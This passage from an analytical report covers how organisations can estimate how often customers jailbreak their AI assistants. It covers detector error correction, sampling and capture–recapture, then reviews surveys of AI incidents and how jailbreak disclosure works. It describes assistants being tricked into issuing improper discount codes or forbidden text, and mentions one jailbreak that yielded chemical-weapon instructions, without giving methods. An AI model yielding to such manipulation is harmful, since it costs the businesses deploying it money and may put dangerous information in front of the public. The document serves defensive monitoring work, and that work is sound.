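Pinterest has the same problem when it measures how often users see posts that break its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues calculate in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) that if 0.1% of views are of such posts, wrongly flagging even 0.1% of harmless views makes about half of all detections false.

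A detector can also be much better at recognising some attacks than others. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) tested a classifier that sorts reports of AI incidents into categories. Its positive predictive value ranged from 13% to 93% across categories. It had trouble distinguishing incidents in which somebody exposed a system's hidden instructions from those in which somebody overrode them. To count persona-based attacks separately, the shop would need error rates for those attacks.

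### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

If the shop knows how often its detector errs, it can work back from the number of alarms. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen described the method for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which shows that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive the correction by adding up true and false alarms:

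flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence, here measured per conversation, gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the shop, this is (0.005795 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.000795 / 0.795 = 0.001. The correction recovers the true prevalence of 0.1%.

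In practice, the shop would have to estimate the specificity, and a small error in that estimate would greatly change the number of attacks it infers from the same 5,795 alarms.

| Assumed specificity | Estimated prevalence | Estimated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 99.3% | −0.152% | −1,520 |
| 99.4% | −0.026% | −258 |
| 99.5% (correct) | 0.100% | 1,000 |
| 99.6% | 0.226% | 2,255 |
| 99.7% | 0.351% | 3,507 |

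A specificity of 99.4% would produce about 6,000 false alarms, more than the detector raised in total. The negative estimate therefore shows that the assumed specificity doesn't fit the shop's traffic. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction to measure how often reviewers of scientific papers made similar comments, sets negative estimates to zero. A shop that did this could report no attacks in a year that had 1,000. An overestimate of 2,255 attacks would be harder to notice, because that number is plausible.

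Errors in sensitivity matter much less than errors in specificity. If staff believed the detector caught 70% of attacks instead of 80%, they would estimate a prevalence of 0.114%. To estimate the number of attacks to within 10%, they would need to know the specificity to within about 0.008 percentage points.

Suppose staff test the detector on 100 known attacks and 10,000 known harmless conversations. The formula from Edwards and colleagues then gives a 95% confidence interval for the prevalence of −0.075% to 0.275%. An interval calculated this way would contain the true value in 95% of such studies. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the specificity. Reducing it to 0.05 percentage points either way would take about 121,000 harmless conversations. But staff who collected these by reading random traffic would also find about 121 attacks, enough to estimate the prevalence to within about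 18% without the detector.

The correction is more useful when researchers are looking for something common. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a model labelled 2,977 British police incident logs and found evidence of substance misuse in 12.8% of them. After human reviewers checked some of its labels, the corrected figure was 5.0%, with a 95% interval of 3.7% to 6.5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to models that grade other models' answers. In one of its examples, about 200 human-labelled answers are enough for an interval ten percentage points wide. An interval that wide may be precise enough for a test score, but it is too wide to estimate the shop's rate of attacks, which is only a hundredth of that width.

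Specificity can also change even if the detector stays the same. If an advert encouraged customers to ask the assistant to play a garden designer, the detector might flag another 1,000 harmless conversations. With the old specificity, the formula would then give a prevalence of 0.226%, more than double the true figure, even though the number of attacks had not changed. Dobi and colleagues treat sudden rises at Pinterest as suspect until people have checked the posts behind them.

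Asking several models to check each conversation would not necessarily determine the detector's specificity. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) points out that different models, and different wordings of the same question, may produce related errors, in which case it may be possible to give only upper and lower bounds. If the shop knew only that its detector's specificity was between 99.3% and 99.7%, the prevalence could be anything from zero to 0.35%.

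The same reasoning applies to the 0.05% of queries that Anthropic's detector flagged in December 2025. Cunningham and colleagues do not report what share of attacks it catches in real traffic. If we assume it caught 80% of attacks on the subject it covers, the prevalence would be 0.0625% if every alarm was correct and zero if every alarm was false. If it caught only 10%, the upper bound would be 0.5%.

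If a detector raises no alarms, the Rogan–Gladen estimate will be zero or negative, whatever the detector's specificity. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes such a case in an ordering assistant deployed by a Singapore coffee brand. The study used simulated conversations and looked for faults of any kind, such as items missing from an order, not for attacks. The automatic check meant to stop faulty conversations flagged none of 100, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in the same conversations.

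The check failed mainly because the developers had not connected it to a model's notes, which recorded a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. An organisation could lose evidence of attacks in the same way, even if its logs were complete and its detector had identified the attacks.

### Reading conversations at random

Staff could also read conversations picked at random, whether or not the detector flagged them. If one conversation in 10,000 contains an attack, the chance of finding at least one among n conversations is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. This reaches 95% when n is about 30,000. Reading that many conversations at 30 seconds each would take 250 hours.

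*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a related rule to surgeons. If a complication has not occurred in n operations, the upper limit of the 95% interval for its probability is 3/n. A shop that read 300 conversations and found no attacks could rule out only a prevalence above about 1%, or 10,000 attacks per million conversations. If it read 30,000 and found none, the limit would be one in 10,000, or 100 per million.

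Measuring the rate of attacks takes far more reading than finding one example. The standard error of a count of rare events is roughly the square root of the count, so staff would need to find about 96 attacks to estimate the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence. If one conversation in 10,000 contained an attack, they would have to read about 960,000 conversations.

Missed attacks can add up to a large number even if they occur in a very small share of conversations. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) used one model to sort conversations into toxic and non-toxic, and a second program to flag the model's likely mistakes. People then checked a random sample of 4,800 conversations that the model had labelled non-toxic and the second program had not flagged. Four (0.083%) were toxic, with a 95% interval of 0.023% to 0.213%.

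That is a good result for a classifier. But if 0.083% of the shop's 994,205 unflagged conversations contained attacks, the detector would have missed about 830, more than it caught. Based on the interval, the number missed could be anywhere from about 230 to 2,100.

### What counts as one attack

People who attack an assistant often try many times. Suppose one customer makes 500 of the shop's 1,000 attacks, nine customers make 40 each, and 140 customers make one each. Suppose also that the shop has 400,000 customers, and that conversations average ten messages if they contain an attack and four if they don't.

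| Unit (invented figures) | Involving an attack | Total | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 150 | 400,000 | 0.04% |
| Conversations | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.10% |
| Messages, counting whole conversations | 10,000 | 4,006,000 | 0.25% |

All three percentages are correct. The share of customers best shows how widespread the behaviour is, while the share of conversations is more useful for estimating how many alarms staff will have to review. If the shop blocked its most persistent attacker, the share of conversations would fall by half, but the number of attacking customers would fall only from 150 to 149.

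A persistent attacker can also make a detector look better than it is. The shop's detector might have caught all 500 of that customer's attacks because they used the same wording, but only 300 of the 500 attacks by everyone else. Its sensitivity would then be 80% overall but 60% for the other attackers. If staff kept using 80% after blocking the customer, they would estimate a prevalence of 0.037% when the true figure was 0.050%.

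Staff also have to agree on what counts as a successful attack. Suppose the assistant offered an improper discount in 90 of the 1,000 attacks and produced a discount code in 40, and the checkout accepted three of the codes. The success rate could be 9%, 4% or 0.3%. Whether the checkout accepts a code affects the shop's losses, but the assistant should have refused to produce the code in the first place.

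Researchers also set different thresholds for counting an attack as successful. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a classifier from HarmBench, a standard set of tests for harmful behaviour. The classifier does not count vague or very short responses, and it counts a request for a program as successful only if the model writes some relevant code. An answer could easily pass this test without the level of detail that Cunningham and colleagues required.

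Even people working from the same written definitions disagree. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently check 80 of the ordering assistant's conversations without seeing the automatic scores. One found defects in 15 conversations (19%) and the other in nine (11%), with eight in common. They agreed on 90% of the conversations, but mostly on ones where neither found a defect. In seven of the eight disagreements, one person had missed a real defect.

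Lee and colleagues' correction assumes that people agree on the right answer or have a fixed procedure for settling disagreements. The resulting confidence interval does not account for any remaining doubt about what counts as an attack.

### Traffic that nobody logged

So far, the shop has logged everything. Suppose instead that it logs 30% of its traffic, where 0.04% of conversations contain an attack, and that the rate in the unlogged 70% is 0.12%. The true prevalence is:

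0.30 × 0.04% + 0.70 × 0.12% = 0.096%

The true attack rate is 2.4 times the rate in the logs. In a million conversations, there would be 960 attacks, but staff who applied the logged rate to all traffic would estimate 400. Reading more of the logged conversations would make them more confident in that estimate without correcting it.

The two rates could differ because the logged and unlogged products have different customers, or because attackers avoid logged accounts, as some resellers of stolen access did. The logged products can also have the higher rate if the shop logs only those it considers most at risk.

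Statisticians can sometimes correct for missing records. Edwards and colleagues describe a survey in East Africa in which 19 of 244 pregnant participants refused an HIV test. Those who refused were younger on average and more educated. Giving more weight to tested participants who resembled those who refused raised the estimated HIV prevalence from 2.4% to 2.5%.

The shop could do something similar if its metadata log covered all traffic. For example, if most unlogged conversations took place at night, it could give more weight to logged night-time conversations. This works only if logged and unlogged conversations with the same metadata are equally likely to contain an attack. It would fail if attackers had chosen the unlogged product because it had no log.

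A better solution is to log a small random sample of the unlogged traffic. If the shop stored 1% of its 700,000 unlogged conversations, it would expect to find about eight attacks in 7,000, which would give a 95% interval of roughly 0.05% to 0.23% for the attack rate. That is imprecise, but it would suggest that the logged rate of 0.04% was too low for the rest of the traffic.

### Comparing two incomplete lists

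The shop may also learn of attacks in more than one way. Its staff might confirm 120 attacks from the detector's alarms, and its accounts department might find 30 by investigating strange orders, with 12 attacks on both lists.

Biologists estimate animal populations from overlaps like this. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later see how many fish in a second catch have marks. This method is called capture–recapture. In the shop's case, the detector found 12 of the accounts department's 30 attacks, or 40%. If it found 40% of all attacks, the total is 120 / 0.40 = 300. The general formula is:

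total = first list × second list / number on both lists

The two lists contain 138 different attacks, so the estimate implies that another 162 went unnoticed. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) also gives the Chapman estimator, a less biased version of the formula. This version gives a total of about 288, with an approximate 95% interval of 179 to 396.

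The method assumes that being on one list makes an attack neither more nor less likely to be on the other. But an attack that is easy for the detector to catch may also be easy for the accounts department to notice. The overlap is then too large and the estimate too low. If there were 600 attacks, independent lists would share about six, so an overlap of 12 would halve the estimate to 300.

A detector that blocks attacks has the opposite effect and makes the estimate too high, because a blocked customer cannot place a strange order for the accounts department to find. If there were 200 attacks, independent lists would share 18. If blocking reduced the overlap to 12, the estimate would still be 300. Poor record-keeping can also reduce the overlap. If the order system and the chat log had no common identifier, staff might fail to match three of the 12 shared attacks, and the estimate would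 rise to 400.

Lists of the attacks caught by two detectors would be a particularly poor choice for this estimate. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, the scores from two text classifiers were more closely related than those from a text classifier and Anthropic's probe, so attacks that one text classifier missed were more likely to get past the other.

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), a study of deaths in the Gaza conflict, explains that researchers see only the cases that appear on at least one list and have to infer the rest from them. Some attacks on the shop's assistant may have had no chance of being recorded by either channel. For example, if a customer gets forbidden text from the assistant in a way that fools the detector, and never places an order, neither channel records the attack.

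Doerfler and colleagues avoid dependence between lists by making one of them a random sample. To estimate how many breast cancer patients in Atlanta had a recurrence, they combined hospitals' reports with a review of the records of 200 patients chosen at random, whether or not a hospital had reported a recurrence. The shop can do the same by reading a random sample of conversations, chosen regardless of what the detector or the accounts department found.

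### A measurement the shop could carry out

With complete logs, the shop can have people read a random sample of the conversations its detector flagged and another of those it did not, then scale up the results. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which looked for pregnancies mentioned in police reports of car crashes, takes a related approach. About one in 1,000 reports mentioned a pregnancy, so a correction applied to every report would have been meaningless. The researchers instead applied it only to a group of reports in which pregnancies were far more common.

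| Sample (invented) | Conversations read | Attacks found | Attacks each one represents | Estimated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 5,795 flagged | 1,000 | 138 | 5.8 | 800 |
| From 994,205 unflagged | 30,000 | 6 | 33.1 | 199 |
| Total | 31,000 | 144 | | 999 |

The 95% interval for the prevalence is roughly 0.08% to 0.12%. If staff had picked all 31,000 conversations at random without using the detector, the interval would have been about 0.065% to 0.135%. The shop doesn't need to know its detector's specificity in advance, because people check the alarms directly. Pinterest similarly samples more heavily from posts that a model scores as risky, then adjusts for this. Dobi and colleagues report that, for the same number of labels, these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted only by views.

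Before anyone reads the conversations, the organisation has to write down the period covered, the unit to be counted, and what qualifies as an attack and a success, with examples of difficult cases. The people who label the conversations should not know which ones the detector flagged, because they may otherwise copy its mistakes. Two people should label each conversation independently, and a third should settle disagreements. The organisation should report how often the first two disagreed.

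If two people each spent 30 seconds on every conversation, they would need more than 500 hours altogether, which is too much for most small companies. A language model could read the 30,000 unflagged conversations first. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, people would have to check about 30 false alarms along with up to six real attacks. They should still read a few hundred of the others at random, although a sample that small would reveal only a serious failure. Attacks that both the model and the original detector missed would probably remain hidden, so the shop should describe its estimate as a minimum.

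Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation at Pinterest between the prevalence of violations and the number of confirmed user reports, so counting complaints, though easier, may not give a reliable estimate.

The published result should include the sample sizes, the detector's error rates, the share of traffic with no log and the confidence interval. If the same customer appears many times in the sample, staff should calculate the interval by customer, because 50 attacks by one customer provide less information than 50 by different customers.

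An interval of 0.08% to 0.12% would let the shop notice if attacks doubled the following year, but not if they rose by a tenth. The shop would know less about how many attacks succeeded. If the assistant produced a discount code in 4% of attacks, the 144 attacks in the sample would include only about six successes, too few to estimate precisely how many successful attacks the shop had failed to report.

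## What organisations say in surveys about their AI incidents

Surveys of security staff can reveal incidents that organisations never made public. However, the share of organisations with an AI-related incident ranged from 13% to 78% in such surveys in 2025 and 2026. The figures vary so widely mainly because the sponsors counted different events, few of which were jailbreaks.

### How two surveys reached 78%

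In May 2026, the security company Check Point announced that 78% of organisations had reported confirmed or suspected AI-related incidents over the past year. According to its *AI Adoption Creates Critical Cloud Security Gaps for Enterprises* (2026), 54% had experienced an incident, and another 24% lacked the visibility to confirm whether they had. TechInformed describes this 24% slightly differently, as organisations that suspect an incident but lack the telemetry (data that systems record about their own operation) to confirm it. It is unclear whether the 78% would include the garden furniture shop, which might have neither records nor suspicions.

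Most of the incidents were probably not jailbreaks. TechInformed lists unauthorised use of AI tools (41%), attacks using AI-generated content, such as phishing messages or deepfakes (37%), and leaks of sensitive data to or through AI services (32%). Prompt attacks may have caused some of the leaks, but others may have happened when employees pasted sensitive data, such as a customer list, into a public chatbot.

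DigiCert, which sells tools for verifying the identity of people, devices and software, arrived at the same percentage in a different way. For its *AI Trust Outlook* (2026), Propeller Insights surveyed 1,001 IT and cybersecurity decision-makers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia in May 2026. Of these, 78% had experienced AI-related incidents or identified AI-related vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that somebody could exploit. The furniture shop would count towards the 78% if it tested its assistant, found that it gave away discounts and fixed the fault before any customer noticed. DigiCert (2026) nevertheless headlined its press release "78% Reporting Incidents". The company's field chief technology officer, Mike Nelson, sorted the incidents into four types for TechBuzz (2026), starting with employees who give sensitive company information to AI tools.

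Rates were lower in surveys that left out vulnerabilities and cases that could not be confirmed. The email-security company Proofpoint (2026) surveyed more than 1,400 security professionals in 12 countries in January 2026, and 42% reported a suspicious or confirmed AI-related incident. The compliance-software company Sprinto asked about "major" incidents, and nearly one in three organisations reported one, according to Business Today's *AI Governance Gap* (2026).

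The lowest rates come from the Ponemon Institute's annual data breach study for IBM, whose AI figures count only breaches of AI models or applications. IBM (2025) reported that 13% of organisations had experienced such a breach, and IBM (2026) put the share at more than 20%. But every organisation studied (600 in 2025 and 602 in 2026) had suffered a data breach, so the percentages do not apply to organisations in general. If, for example, 40% of all organisations had a breach in a given year and a fifth of those had one involving AI, only 8% of all organisations would have had an AI breach.

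### Questions about prompt attacks

The research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders in North America, Europe, the Middle East, Africa and Asia-Pacific between March and May 2025. Of these, 32% said their organisation had faced an attack on AI applications "that leveraged the application prompt" in the previous 12 months. This wording covers jailbreaks and prompt injections together. It also covers failed attempts, so an organisation that blocked one attack counts the same as one that lost money to hundreds.

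In Infosecurity Magazine's *Deepfake Attacks Hit Two-Thirds of Businesses*, Gartner analyst Akif Khan said that about two-thirds of respondents had seen no attack and about 5% had had a major incident. That 5% is some 15 organisations, or roughly one in six of those that had noticed an attack.

For organisations with a public chatbot, an answer of "no attack" is hard to believe. On the free chat site that Zhao and colleagues studied, at least 0.26% of IP addresses sent one of seven well-known jailbreak prompts. If the furniture shop's customers did so at a tenth of that rate, and 10,000 of them used the assistant in a year, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 93% (1 − 0.99974¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). Some of Gartner's respondents may have had only internal AI tools, which outsiders cannot reach. The others had probably received attempts that nobody noticed, although those attempts may all have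 failed.

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports prompt injection separately, but only among breaches. Breaches involving prompt injection led to average losses of $5.89 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches in the study. Getting an assistant to write something forbidden would not normally cause a data breach, so the study covers only the rare prompt attacks that do great damage. The most common causes of AI breaches were in the surrounding systems: compromised programming interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%).

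A survey by the AI-security company HiddenLayer (2026) found a similar pattern. Its respondents most often named malware hidden in public model and code repositories as the source of AI breaches (35%). Such a breach could happen without anyone typing a prompt, so counting every "AI breach" in these surveys as a jailbreak would overstate the number of damaging jailbreaks, even though they miss a great many harmless ones.

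### Organisations that cannot tell

In HiddenLayer's survey, 31% of organisations did not know whether they had experienced an AI security breach in the past 12 months. This statistic probably best fits the claim about missing logs, but the survey's sample is unclear. HiddenLayer's press release of 18 March 2026 gives the sample as 250 IT and security leaders, while the web page for the same report, *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), advertises research from more than 500 security professionals, and neither explains the difference.

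The discrepancy in sample size matters less than how HiddenLayer found its respondents. If they were a random sample, the margin of error on the 31% would be about six percentage points with 250 people and four with 500. But the sample may not be random, because people who already worry about AI security may be more willing to answer. It is also unclear why the 31% did not know. Some may have had no logs, some may have had logs that nobody searched, and others may have worked in a different department from the people who would know.

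Surveys normally ask one person to answer for a whole organisation, so when that person doesn't know something, the organisation can appear not to know it either. In 2026 ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, asked respondents how long it would take to halt an AI system in a security incident, and reported that 56% did not know. Colleagues of some of those respondents might have known, although only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented shutdown process that it regularly tested.

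In a survey by the security-testing company Cobalt, reported by TechIntelPro, 20% of organisations said they had had a security incident involving a language model in the past year, 18% were unsure and 19% preferred not to answer. If the definite answers were right, the true share was between 20% and 57%, depending on how many of the organisations that were unsure or declined to answer had an incident. Better logs might help the unsure organisations find out whether they had one, but would not persuade the others to answer.

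Only 8% of organisations in IBM's 2025 study did not know whether anyone had compromised their AI systems. All the organisations in the study had recently dealt with a breach, and investigating one breach may turn up evidence of others. This would explain part of the gap between IBM's 8% and HiddenLayer's 31%, though the two companies' questions may also have differed.

Questions about confidence are harder to interpret. Proofpoint reports that 52% of respondents were "not fully confident" that their AI security controls would detect a compromised AI, but a cautious manager who expected the controls to catch nine attacks in ten could give that answer. TechInformed reports that in a Cloud Security Alliance survey, paid for by the AI-security company Zenity, only 16% had high confidence in detecting threats specific to AI agents, and 47% had experienced a security incident involving an agent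 in the past year.

| Survey | Period | Sample | What respondents reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2025 edition | Mar 2024–Feb 2025 | 600 breached organisations | Breach of AI models or applications | 13%; another 8% did not know |
| IBM, 2026 edition | Mar 2025–Feb 2026 | 602 breached organisations | Breach of AI models or applications | Over 20% |
| Gartner | Mar–May 2025 | 302 cybersecurity leaders | Attack through an AI application's prompt | 32% |
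| Proofpoint | Jan 2026 | Over 1,400 security professionals | Suspicious or confirmed AI-related incident | 42% |
| Check Point | Early 2026 | 1,042 security and IT professionals | AI-related incident | 54%; another 24% could not confirm |
| DigiCert | May 2026 | 1,001 IT and security decision-makers | AI-related incident or vulnerability | 78% |
| HiddenLayer | Published Mar 2026 | 250 or over 500 | Not knowing whether an AI breach occurred | 31% |

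Of these results, Check Point's 24% most directly supports the idea that missing records hide incidents, because the answer itself includes that explanation. But it covers AI incidents in general, not just jailbreaks. An organisation that cannot tell whether its staff use unapproved chatbots is missing records from its office computers, and logging the content of conversations with its own customer assistant would not supply them.

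### Breaches that organisations knew about and did not report

HiddenLayer also reports that 53% of organisations had withheld a breach report because they feared a backlash, even though 85% supported mandatory disclosure. Organisations can only withhold reports of breaches they have noticed, so if the 53% is even roughly right, much under-reporting happens after detection, and logging would not prevent it.

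HiddenLayer's 53% and 31% are hard to reconcile if they describe the same organisations, the same 12 months and the same kind of breach. The 53% must have known of a breach and the 31% did not know whether they had had one, so at most 16% could have been sure that they had none. That would mean far more AI breaches than in IBM's study, where most organisations that had suffered some kind of breach reported none involving AI. More likely, the 53% covers a longer period, includes ordinary breaches, or is a percentage only of organisations that had had a breach. HiddenLayer's release does not specify which, or whether the missing report was to a regulator, to customers or to the public.

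Organisations often keep ordinary security breaches to themselves too. The best comparison is DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), an official British survey that Ipsos carried out between August and December 2025. In that survey, 43% of businesses had identified a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. Of those, 81% told their directors and 62% kept an internal record, but only 40% reported their most disruptive breach to anyone outside the business.

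The other 60% may have had little to report, since most of the breaches were phishing attempts and the median business put the cost of its worst one at £0. A shop that deletes a fake invoice without reporting it isn't necessarily hiding anything, and the same may be true of a shop whose assistant is tricked into writing something rude. HiddenLayer's question differs because it gives fear of a backlash as the reason for not reporting, which implies that respondents thought people outside the organisation would have cared.

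### What engineering teams record

Surveys of people who build AI products suggest that organisations keep records much more often than the claim implies. LangChain, which makes software for building AI agents, ran a public survey from 18 November to 2 December 2025 and received 1,340 responses. Its report, *State of Agent Engineering*, states that 89% of respondents had some form of observability, meaning tools that show what an agent does as it runs, and 62% had detailed tracing, which lets a developer inspect each step and tool call. Among respondents with agents in production, these shares were 94% and 71.5%.

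This is evidence against the claim that organisations do not log, at least for this group. However, a team can count as having observability if it records only timings, errors and costs. Even a detailed trace may lack the conversation text if the developers kept the default settings of a tool such as OpenTelemetry. The 71.5% is therefore closer to an upper limit than an estimate of the share of these production teams that have usable content logs.

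Tracing for debugging also differs from security monitoring. LangChain lists the purposes of tracing as debugging failures, improving performance and building trust. A developer might open a trace because a refund failed or a customer waited too long for an answer. A successful jailbreak causes no malfunction or customer complaint, so nobody opens its trace unless they are looking for attacks.

Online evaluation, in which people or programs score an agent's real conversations, comes closer to monitoring. In LangChain's survey, 37.3% of all respondents used it, as did 44.8% of those with agents in production. Since 71.5% of the production group had full tracing, at least 26.7% of that group had full tracing but did not routinely score live conversations. Whether scoring reveals a jailbreak depends on what the team scores. Checking that the furniture assistant sticks to its guidelines could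 catch it writing Python for a customer, but a correct answer that it should have refused to give could still score highly on factual accuracy.

Active defences appear to be rarer still. TechInformed reports that in Check Point's survey, 17% of organisations had broadly deployed runtime controls, such as filters on a model's inputs and outputs, and 56% had no formal security testing for their generative AI applications or tested them only occasionally. The two surveys reached different people, so their percentages cannot be compared directly, but they suggest that many teams record what their AI does without checking it for attacks.

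LangChain's respondents were unusual as well. They chose to answer a survey from a company that sells tracing tools, 63% worked in technology, and about half worked at organisations with fewer than 100 people. More than 57% had agents in production. Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025) surveyed engineering and AI leaders and found that only 95 of 1,837 respondents (5%) had agents in production. Because the two surveys differ elevenfold on this measure, LangChain's 89% is a poor guide to what logs an ordinary retailer keeps.

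### Do organisations that monitor more find more?

None of the surveys described here compares how many jailbreaks organisations with and without content logs confirmed or disclosed. Such a comparison would also need to account for whether anyone searches the logs, and for how many conversations each assistant handles, because a busy assistant will attract more attacks.

Proofpoint's results come nearest. It reports that 63% of organisations had AI security coverage in place, that half of the organisations with controls had had a confirmed or suspected incident, and that 42% of all organisations had had one. If "coverage" and "controls" mean the same thing, the rate for organisations without controls follows:

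42% = 63% × 50% + 37% × rate without controls

About 28% of organisations without AI security controls reported an incident, so those with controls were nearly twice as likely to report one. The controls may be how these organisations found the incidents, although Proofpoint's headline describes them as happening "despite" the controls.

Organisations may also have bought the controls because of an incident or because they used more AI. Any of these explanations would fit the same percentages. Proofpoint's "controls" need not include a content log. The result is compatible with the claim that better monitoring uncovers more incidents, but cannot confirm it.

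The British government survey shows the same difficulty with ordinary attacks. DSIT and the Home Office warn that it counts only breaches that organisations were able to identify and willing to report, so the true number may be higher. Larger businesses are more likely to report a breach: 42% of micro businesses did so, compared with 46% of small, 65% of medium and 69% of large ones. They are also more likely to have a formal incident response plan, which 21% of micro businesses and 76% of large ones have. Large businesses probably notice a larger share of the attacks they receive, but they also have more staff to receive phishing emails, so they would report more attacks even if they were no better at noticing them.

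This makes year-to-year changes ambiguous. Suppose the furniture shop suffers 40 successful jailbreaks every year and notices 10 of them. If it starts searching its logs and notices 20, it will report twice as many in its next survey, even though the actual number hasn't changed. Better detection could explain part of the rise in AI breaches in IBM's study, from 13% to more than 20%, but wider use of AI and more attacks are equally possible explanations.

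DigiCert's industry figures are weak evidence against the idea that poor records lead to under-reporting. Only 45% of retailers could fully trace an AI system's decisions back to the models and data that produced them, compared with 53% of all respondents. Yet 79% of retailers reported an incident or vulnerability, almost the same as the overall 78%. If poor records hid many incidents, retailers might have reported fewer. But the difference in traceability is small, and being able to trace a decision is not the same as storing conversations.

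### Who pays for the surveys and who answers them

Most of the sponsors sell a remedy for the problem they measured. HiddenLayer sells software that monitors models for attacks, and its release describes its products directly after the results. Check Point likewise follows its 78% figure with a list of its own products. LangChain has the opposite interest because it sells tracing, and it benefits if potential customers think all their competitors already have it. Sponsors also choose which questions to ask and which answers to add together. This does not necessarily make the results false, but the two 78% headlines show how much those choices can matter. eWeek's *AI Governance Gap Widens as Enterprises Report Security Incidents* (2026) cautions that DigiCert's findings are self-reported and not independently verified.

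The respondents also tend to come from organisations that use a lot of AI. In DigiCert's survey, 75% had deployed four or more AI-powered systems in the previous six months. In the British government survey, which aims to represent businesses of every size, only 31% were using AI, adopting it or considering it. About a quarter of those, or roughly 7% of all businesses, had cybersecurity practices for managing the risks of AI. An incident rate from DigiCert's respondents would be badly wrong for British businesses in general, many of which have no AI system to attack.

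Even honest and well-informed staff can undercount incidents, because some have not been discovered yet. IBM's 2025 study put the average time to identify and contain a breach at 241 days, so staff asked about the past 12 months will not yet know about some of that period's breaches. They may never discover a jailbreak that does no visible damage.

A few respondents can also dominate an estimate of the total number of attacks. British businesses that were victims of cybercrime had a median of three crimes in the year but a mean of 19, because a minority had very many. DSIT and the Home Office used the mean to estimate 5.19 million crimes against businesses. If each of the roughly 267,000 victims had suffered three, the total would have been about 800,000. Using the mean is correct, but the estimate then depends heavily on whether a handful of heavily attacked businesses took part and counted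 accurately. An estimate of total jailbreaks based on a survey of companies would have the same problem.

In its *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026), the Office for Statistics Regulation found the official survey's statistics clear and impartial, but asked DSIT to state margins of error more plainly and to show the total population that each sample represents. The vendors' press releases give no margins of error.

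## Why attacks that are found may not be reported

Suppose the garden furniture shop searches its logs and confirms that a customer talked the assistant into producing a discount code. The shop now has enough information to report the attack publicly, but it may consider the matter closed once it has cancelled the code and corrected the system prompt. In HiddenLayer's survey, 53% of organisations had withheld a breach report, which suggests that withholding reports is common, at least for security breaches in general.

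### Reasons to keep a confirmed jailbreak quiet

The shop gains little by publishing the attack. Customers may trust it less, and other people may try the same trick, as they did on the Chevrolet dealership's website after the first screenshots appeared. Providers have more at stake because they advertise how well their models resist attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that this gives developers a reason to understate the severity of what outsiders find. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to developers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release.

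A written record can also become evidence in court. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that documenting a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that this is why some developers leave reports unanswered. They point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill limiting developers' liability for mass harm, although it later withdrew its support. The testimony shows that liability matters to OpenAI, but not that any developer ignored a report because of it.

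If fear of liability does influence companies, it could also discourage them from keeping logs or investigating alarms. Logs would then be missing because companies did not want to have anything to disclose, and requiring them to store conversations would not remove that reluctance.

Other organisations may see nothing to report. Kumari's *Explained* describes Microsoft's view that the severity of a jailbreak depends more on its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, than on the technique. By that standard, a customer who gets the furniture assistant to write a rude poem has found a product defect, which staff would fix as they would a broken link. This is reasonable for the shop, but the same prompt might work on a bank's assistant that can move money, and the bank would not hear about it.

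There is also no agreement on how serious a defect must be before it should be reported. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that developers have no common standard for deciding which jailbreaks to deal with first, and that governments have none for deciding when to act.

### Where a report can go

A person who wants to report a jailbreak may struggle to find anyone who will accept the report. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) that offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks as of August 2026. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws or had no such programme.

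Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so it relies on the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and could flag a response but could not describe the method that had produced it. SpaceXAI directs reports to an email address. Barton-Cooper wrote to that address in October 2025 about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

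OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that produce information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but participants must first sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed, unless the company consents to publication. A researcher whose method also works on another company's model may not be free to warn that company. Anthropic grades submissions at its own discretion, using an internal rubric.

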